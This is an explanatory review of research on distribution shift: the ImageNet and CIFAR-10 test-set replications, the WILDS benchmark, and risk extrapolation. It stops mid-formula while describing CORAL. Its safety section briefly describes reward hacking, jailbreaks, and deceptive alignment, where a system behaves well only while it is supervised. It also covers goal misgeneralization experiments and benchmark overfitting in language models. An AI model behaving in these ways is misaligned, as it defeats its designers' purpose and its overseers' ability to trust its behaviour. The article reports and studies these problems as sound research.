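# Three ICML papers on distribution shift: the ImageNet replication, WILDS and Risk Extrapolation

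## What distribution shift is and why safety researchers study it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is used on later. It can occur when a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, a wildlife camera is moved to another valley, or a chatbot starts carrying out tasks on someone's computer. The accuracy that developers measured before release may then no longer hold. Three papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one from 2019 and two from 2021, examine how large the problem is and whether a change in training can reduce it.

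Developers normally judge a classifier on a held-out test set of labelled examples that they keep out of training. They want to know the population loss, the share of all the examples the model could encounter that it would get wrong. Nobody can compute this, so they estimate it from the error rate on the test set. If the test examples are random draws from the same distribution as future examples, and nobody has tuned the model against them, sampling theory bounds how far the estimate is likely to be from the population loss. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that for a test set of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

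That precision depends on the two distributions being the same. A larger test set reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for a change in the source of the data. In practice, the two distributions usually match because someone made them match. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Data doesn't naturally come shuffled this way. Shuffling also discards the record of what varied from writer to writer, which one would want before using the model on a new writer's digits.

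### Domains, risk and a cow on a beach

Training data can be kept separate by source instead of pooled. A domain, also called an environment, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. A model's risk in domain e is its expected loss there: Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where x is an input from that domain, y is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(x) is. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all domains and minimizes their average loss. A hospital that supplies most of the scans therefore has the most influence on training, and the model can use any feature that lowers the average loss, even one unrelated to the disease.

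Distribution shift is usually illustrated with photographs of cows. If most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a network can score well by telling green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment. It draws on a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the labels a commercial image tagger gave three photographs of cows. For an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but not cow, and for the third photograph its closest label was "mammal". Reliance on the grass is a plausible explanation, but three photographs can't establish why the tagger failed.

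For their measurements in the same paper, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of wild animals from fixed cameras in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from other cameras in the region. It misclassified 19% of animal pictures from the cameras used in training and 41% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut these error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new cameras, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole explanation.

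In the cow example, grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Comparing domains can expose it. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies while the shape of a cow does not. Pooling the photographs hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example. Let X₁ have variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is then a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. A least-squares fit on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). The weight on X₂ is about 0.91 in a domain with σ² = 10 and about 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. ERM gives X₂ most of the weight because X₂ predicts Y more accurately than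 X₁ does in these domains, but its error can be arbitrarily large in a new domain where something else determines X₂.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed. The cow on the beach is an example if the input is the whole photograph, because beach scenes have become more common but the correct label for a picture of a cow is still "cow". Only the relation between the background and the label has changed. A spurious feature can therefore cause errors even when the correct label for every possible input stays the same.

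*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) separates two tasks by how the mix of domains changes. In domain generalization, the test domains were absent from training, as when a tumour detector is used at a new hospital, and researchers usually report the average error. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appeared in training but the proportions change, and researchers usually report the error on the worst group. An average can hide a high error on one group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Its test accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

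Sagawa and colleagues studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the risk of the worst training group instead of the average risk. Under ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%, because the network already fit every training example and no group had any loss left to reduce. When they combined group DRO with early stopping, it rose to 88.3%.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding features that let the same classifier be optimal in every training domain. Grass fails this condition if it is more strongly correlated with cows in one country than in another, while the animal's shape meets it.

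### The safety motive

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents. The others are side effects, reward hacking (scoring well by a trick that defeats the designer's purpose), oversight of work that is impractical to check often, and safe exploration. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. A robot that has found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors could do harm by using them in an office, and one that meets an office pet for the first time might try to wash it with soap.

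Safety researchers worried both that models would fail on new data and that nobody would notice. Some had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. If a model makes a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, a human may never review it. The researchers therefore wanted a model to often perform well on new data and to detect when it was performing badly.

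When only the inputs have changed, which is called covariate shift, a standard correction is to reweight each training example by how much more common its input is in the new data. Amodei and colleagues also warned that the resulting estimate is very noisy unless the old and new data are close, and that the assumption that only the inputs have changed can't be tested. They suggested training on several distributions at once, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will work on the next. WILDS and Risk Extrapolation both build on this idea.

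In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut argues that many safety failures are misgeneralization, meaning incorrect behaviour under distribution shift. The reasoning is that developers would presumably not release a system that misbehaved in training, so if it misbehaves afterwards, something about its situation has probably changed. Plaut's examples include pneumonia detectors that did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, a self-driving car that failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Even deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while humans supervise it, counts as misgeneralization, because the end of supervision is itself a shift.

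Plaut concedes that there are exceptions. Developers can miss rare faults that were there all along, or accept known ones, and several agents can do harm together even if each is safe alone. The framing is also rather loose, because something nearly always differs between training and use. A developer who knows this still has to find out which difference mattered, and whether any training data could have covered it.

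Work on language models uses the same framing. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) treats alignment as a question of generalization and notes that a shift can produce bad behaviour without any deception. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not as an agent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined one possible remedy, an extra stage before the final training to instil the intended motivation. It found that this could help under favourable conditions, but that small amounts of conflicting data later could override it. Most of those experiments used one fairly simple setting and a single run per condition.

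Some of this literature uses "safety" in a different sense. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines specific causes of shift and safety issues, and matches one to the other. The safety issues fall under four headings: security against cyberthreats, fairness, trustworthiness, and "democracy", meaning wide access to AI. For example, the paper links covariate shift to data pruning, which is training on a well-chosen part of a dataset. Both involve learning from one distribution of inputs to do well on another, and pruning lets researchers with little computing power take part. The link is mathematically reasonable, but none of the four headings is about a capable system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend, deceives its overseers or escapes their control.

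### Losing accuracy and pursuing the wrong goal

A model on unfamiliar data can get worse at its task, as when a classifier misses more animals or a robot gets stuck. It can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used a video game in which a mouse must find cheese in a maze that changes from level to level. The agent playing it was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error to collect reward.

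In the original game, the cheese lies at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner throughout training, then placed it randomly again for the test. The agent found its way through the new mazes, ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. The reward was correct, since the agent had received it only for reaching the cheese. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the maze for further experiments, credits the original idea to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger.

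In a companion game, CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at a random location in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

In training, the corner and the cheese went together, as grass and cows did, so the data could not show which one mattered. But the two failures have different consequences, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates with a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected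 repeated penalties, although it could observe each one and would have avoided them all by standing still.

Low reward alone does not distinguish these failures, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal criterion. They compare how probable the behaviour is if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is if it comes from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. A failure is goal misgeneralization if reward is low and the agent hypothesis explains the behaviour better. In a small grid world, the criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong square was an agent, and 0.07 for one that failed to navigate. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so people still have to judge what a realistic system's behaviour seems to aim at.

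Such a shift is also hard to recognize as it happens. Plaut and collaborators let the CoinRun agent ask for help and used several standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs to decide when it should. The more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random. The only change that matters is the new position of a small yellow coin, which alters the picture only slightly.

The three ICML papers deal more with lost performance than with wrong goals. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by the original procedures, and found that every model scored lower on the new images. The other two papers appeared as preprints in 2020 and at ICML in 2021. Koh and colleagues introduced WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets in which shifts from real use lower accuracy. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization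 via Risk Extrapolation*, introduced a training method that reduces the differences in risk between training domains. David Krueger later joined Langosco's study of goal misgeneralization, which suggests that methods like this might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward.

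## New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10: why accuracy fell

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on the image benchmarks ImageNet, in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of much smaller pictures. They compared their models on the same test images year after year, and commonly tuned them on those images too. The models might have become better at recognizing objects, or only better at those particular pictures. Recht and colleagues tried to find out which by collecting new test images the way the benchmarks' makers had collected the old ones.

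For CIFAR-10, the researchers went back to Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original pictures came from. They matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and two graduate students among the authors did the labelling, as students had for the original. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out those that fitted each class. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They kept the sets small in case the makers of the original datasets had already taken the easy pictures and left the hard ones.

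Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, though. AlexNet, an early and influential deep network, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. A model's old score predicted its new one almost exactly:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

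ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images. The formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% for the new ones, and the network scored 67.0%.

### The case against overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Let L be a model's error rate, S the old test set and S′ the new one, and D and D′ the distributions behind them. Then:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

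The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the effect of tuning on the old test set, which can make the error there lower than on other images from the same distribution. The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. The generalization gap, L(D′) − L(S′), is the effect of chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance changes a score by at most about two points at 99.99% confidence, so it can't explain an eleven-point drop.

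One model's scores are not enough to tell whether accuracy fell because of tuning or because the images changed, but comparing many models can help. Later models had been tuned more on the same test set. If tuning had inflated their scores, each extra point on the old images would have brought less than a point on the new ones. Instead, in the linear fits by Recht and colleagues, ten extra points on the old images went with 11.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 16.9 for CIFAR-10.

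This argument can't rule out overfitting that affects all models equally. If tuning had added five points to every model's old score, the line would sit lower but have the same slope. Testing for that would require new images drawn at random from the original distribution, such as part of the original collection that its makers had kept hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either benchmark.

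A harder test should also account for part of a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues sketched a model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse, Φ⁻¹, to each accuracy puts it on the probit scale, where the old and new accuracies lie on a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on this scale. If that loss is 0.5, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.4%, and one with 97.5% falls to 92.8%. The better classifier's lead grows from 2.5 points to 5.4 because the same probit gap covers more percentage points when accuracies are further from 100%. Scores on the old CIFAR-10 test set ran from 83% to 98%, so its steep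 slope could hide a little overfitting.

It is still unclear why heavy reuse of the test sets did so little damage. Recht and colleagues suggested that researchers may learn only a little from each comparison of scores, or that networks trained in similar ways may be too alike for anyone to pick out one that merely suits the test images. The networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, which fits the second explanation.

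### Selection frequency and a biased match

If overfitting was not the main cause, the new images must have been harder in some way. Recht and colleagues suspected the labelling. They showed each candidate image for ImageNet to at least ten workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They mixed original ImageNet images into the same tasks, and these had an average selection frequency of 0.71. They then built three test sets from the same Flickr pool.

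| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution of frequencies in each class | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten images with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets. That gap is about as wide as the range of scores among all the tested convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet. The researchers took the headline drop of 11 to 14 points from the matched set because its selection frequencies looked closest to the original's.

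*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the selection frequencies of the old and new test sets only looked close. An image's true selection frequency is the share of people in general who would select it. Ten workers give a noisy estimate of that share, and matching on a noisy estimate pulls the new set towards the pool it comes from. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of people would select a hard image and 90% an easy one. The Flickr pool is 80% hard and 20% easy, while ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered it, is 20% hard and 80% easy. Now take the images that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A hard image gets eight votes about 12% of the time and an easy one about 19% of the time. Among the Flickr images with eight votes, 71% are therefore hard, and the average true frequency is 69%. Among the ImageNet images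 with eight votes, the average is 86%, so a researcher who paired the images by votes would wrongly think that their true frequencies matched.

Using more workers per image reduces the bias but never fully removes it. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet follow a slightly higher one. After matching with n workers per image, a share (α + β)/(n + α + β) of the new set is distributed like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, that share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

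The original votes could not reveal the problem because they had been used to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look as if they always land heads until someone flips them again. The team therefore showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images that were supposed to match them. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly. The bias also appeared in the 2019 data. When the team repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12% to 14%.

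They then estimated how the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those votes are noisy too, so they tried two further corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may also come from how the images were selected, because the original images had in effect passed two rounds of selection, one when ImageNet was new and one years later, while the new images had passed only the later one.

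Another possible cause is that many photographs show more than one object. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relabelled the new ImageNet images and found at least two valid labels for about 48% of them. A model that names a visible object other than the labelled one is marked wrong. But the old images have this problem too. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite examined 1,000 images from both sets and found several labels for 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. That difference of 4.4 points could explain only a small part of the original drop in accuracy.

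The correction also changes the slope for ImageNet, from 1.13 ± 0.05 in Engstrom and colleagues' own fit to 1.01 ± 0.09, so better models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old. This weakens the argument against overfitting but doesn't reverse it. Even at the low end of that interval, a model that gained ten points on the old images would gain about nine on the new ones, so most of the decade's progress was real. The remaining 3.6 points could still include overfitting common to all models. Engstrom and colleagues did not correct the CIFAR-10 result.

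### How far the linear trend extends

If accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data this well, a method meant to make models robust should beat the prediction. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls this margin effective robustness. The paper fits a line to the accuracies of standard models and measures how far above it another model lies. By the ImageNet formula above, ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of 0.3 percentage points, because its measured accuracy is 67.0% and its predicted accuracy is 66.7%. Without such a baseline, a method that only improves accuracy in general can appear to improve robustness.

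Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them built or trained for robustness. Methods that helped against artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, mostly did not help with natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. On the new ImageNet images, one network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, meaning it scored that much higher than expected from its accuracy on the original test set. Another network, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.23 points lower than expected.

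In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the search to over 3,000 models and to other kinds of shift, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and tumour slides from WILDS. The table gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to its 2019 replication | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to its 2019 replication | 0.996 |
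| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with plain Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. On the tumour slides, there was no clear line. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.

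Miller and colleagues proved that new accuracy is linearly related to old accuracy on the probit scale in a simple case. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. On that scale, any linear classifier's new accuracy is then a constant times its old accuracy, with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. When d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to whatever the classifier relies on. The proof therefore assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. A change in a spurious feature that the models learned breaks this assumption.

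Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this to criticize the benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that the positive trend disappears when these conditions hold. The trend persists in most of the leading datasets they audited. They argue that good results on such datasets are therefore weak evidence about whether a model relies on grass to recognize cows.

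A positive trend over a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the unfamiliar test examples for subsets on which the better models did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. On a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset contained only 6% of the images.

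Because the search is designed to find negative correlations, it might find them in any data, so the team checked the subsets on models that had played no part in the search. Neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images showed the same reversal. The subsets also had some medical meaning, since models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A hospital can't use the method to find out how closely its own patients will resemble the bad subset.

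Noisy labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with handwritten digits whose colour partly reveals the label. The correlation was positive when few training labels were wrong and negative when many were. Stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels kept the correlation positive.

The choice of score matters too. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which studies changes in how labels are distributed across data sources, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether a language model's success on one unfamiliar test set predicts its success on another, after controlling for performance on familiar data. The correlation varied with the model and the pair of test sets, and was sometimes negative.

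Developers can check for a trend in accuracy before anyone has labelled the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer on old and on new data. When accuracy on the new data had a strong linear relationship with accuracy on the old data, agreement followed nearly the same line, and the trend in agreement was weak when the trend in accuracy was.

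### Safety tests and fresh questions for language models

Developers of safety-critical systems would like to treat a high test score as evidence that a system will behave safely in use. In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy after release. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates a malicious-prompt filter that reads the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out examples from the datasets used in training, the filter's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.997. On datasets not used in training, it was 0.912, so the filter got the order wrong about 9% of the time instead of 0.3%. Testing on new prompts from the original sources would probably have missed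 this drop, as testing on the held-out examples did.

New test questions address a different worry for language models, which may have seen the old questions and answers because their training data include much of the internet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, name the ImageNet replication as a major inspiration. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public test of school arithmetic. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those of GSM8k.

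The team also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, scored about the same on both sets, but they were so weak that a difference might not have shown.

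Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new arithmetic problems. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. This pattern is better evidence of overfitting than anything in the ImageNet study, where every model's accuracy fell, as one would expect if the new images were harder. Harder arithmetic problems would probably have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in families of similar ability.

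Leaked questions seem to be only part of the cause. Models that gave the old test questions a higher probability, a sign of having seen them, tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark or had chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. The overfitted models had not merely memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

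*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applies a similar design to TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It compares twenty models on the public questions and on a new set, and reports that the public scores are inflated. The method accepts a new set only if four statistical tests find no difference between it and the old one. These tests are a sensible precaution, but they can miss a small difference, and the ImageNet case shows that a small difference in selection can have a large effect on accuracy.

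Testing a model on new questions of the same kind doesn't measure how well it performs on other kinds. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that was specialized for one distribution of problems through reinforcement learning. It beat its baseline on similar problems, but its advantage shrank as the problems became less similar, until it did worse than the baseline.

The practical lesson for capability evaluations is to keep some questions private and to replace them. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, promising to release it by June 2025. They still had to send questions to companies' servers to test proprietary models, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked. The consequences of a leak depend on what the test measures. A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous skills will look more dangerous than it is, which may waste its developer's time and money.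 If the leaked test measures truthfulness or the quality of a safety filter, the developer may release a system that is less safe than its score suggests.

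## WILDS: ten datasets with shifts found in real use

The new ImageNet test set closely imitated the old one, but data can change much more in real use, as when a tumour detector moves to a hospital that stains its tissue samples differently. Before WILDS, researchers who tested training methods against distribution shift mostly used artificial changes, such as recoloured digits, or combined very different sources, such as cartoons for training and photographs for testing. Methods that succeed on such data may not work on the shifts found in real use. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

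WILDS contains ten datasets, chosen and adapted with experts from the relevant fields to meet three criteria. The shift had to make standard models perform substantially worse. The training-test split and the scoring had to reflect a real application. The training data had to offer some way to learn robustness, because no model can cope with every possible shift. Each dataset therefore contains several training domains and records which domain each example came from, so that a method can compare them.

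Five of the datasets test domain generalization, one tests subpopulation shift, and four combine the two. In FMoW, for example, the test satellite images were taken in later years than the training images but cover the same regions of the world.

### Unfamiliar fields and difficult fields

Applying the first criterion requires measuring the drop in performance. Researchers usually test a model on unseen data from the training domains, test it again on the new domains, and subtract. But the two test sets may differ in difficulty. In the GlobalWheat dataset, for example, a model is trained to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs of European fields, then tested on North American and Australian ones. If the wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would score lower.

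Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. For wheat, they moved half of the test images into the training set, replacing other images to keep its size the same, and tested on the other half. A model trained only on European fields scored 49.6%, and one trained on the mixture scored 63.3%, a difference of 13.7 points. The usual comparison gave 77.1% on European fields and 51.2% elsewhere, a drop almost twice as large. Some of the test fields were hard even for the model trained on the mixture, which scored only 34.7% on one set of photographs from Maricopa, Arizona.

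This approach needs many labelled examples from the test domains, and most of the datasets don't have enough to set aside. Koh and colleagues accepted the usual comparison for datasets with many domains assigned at random to training or testing, as with wildlife cameras, because the two sets should then be about equally hard. They also used it for some other datasets where they had no better option.

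### Tumours at a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of 50 slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists marked the tumours. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and a model has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

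The researchers trained on data from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on a fifth. They chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the result is not an estimate for a typical new hospital. They trained the same network ten times, each time with a different random seed for its starting values and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

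The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% may partly reflect differences in difficulty. The fifth hospital's patches may be harder for any model, and the model had an advantage on the held-out patches because they came from the same slides as the training patches. To test this, the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least half of the drop, and probably more, therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity, since a single slide is little to learn from.

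The ten networks' scores also varied widely at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Their scores at the fourth hospital varied much less and did not reliably predict which networks would do well at the fifth. A buyer who tested such a network at one outside hospital could still find that it did poorly at the next. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun of the standard training in which one network scored 96.6% at familiar hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others.

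### Toxic comments and the worst group

CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic. Crowdworkers also marked whether the comment mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Earlier classifiers had learned to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity, so they flagged harmless comments.

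Koh and colleagues split the comments about each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 overlapping groups, and score a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Without the split, a model could be equally accurate on two identities even if it wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned by standard training, was right on 92.2% of all comments but on only 56.0% of the worst group. It typically failed by missing toxic comments. For example, it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mentioned other religions. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, so a model that predicts "not toxic" too often still does well on average.

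This comparison doesn't control for difficulty either. Crowdworkers may disagree more about comments on some identities, which would make those labels noisier. One could test this by training a model on a single group, but the groups are too small. Comments that mention Black people, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

### The other eight datasets

All eight remaining datasets show a drop under standard training. Scores are percentages except for poverty mapping, which uses a correlation.

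| Dataset and task | Domain | Metric | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells in microscope images | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: biochemical activity of molecules | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
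| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: household wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: star rating from the text of a review | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 |
| Py150: code completion | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

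Only RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap have in-distribution scores from a model trained partly on the test domains, so their performance drops are the easiest to attribute to distribution shift.

The size of a drop also depends on the metric. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score for each species and averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The iWildCam model lost 16 points of macro F1 at new cameras, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because endangered species are rare and matter most to ecologists, but a user who mainly wanted to count common animals would see a much smaller problem.

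Shifts can also compound. In FMoW, accuracy differed little between regions until the researchers tested on later years, when some regions fell well behind.

### Training methods that did not help

Koh and colleagues next tried three training methods that use the domain labels: IRM, group DRO and CORAL, short for correlation alignment. CORAL works on a network's features, the activations in its last layer. Let μ_d be the mean of the features in domain d and C_d their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. In outline, CORAL minimizes

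average loss + λ Σ (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²),

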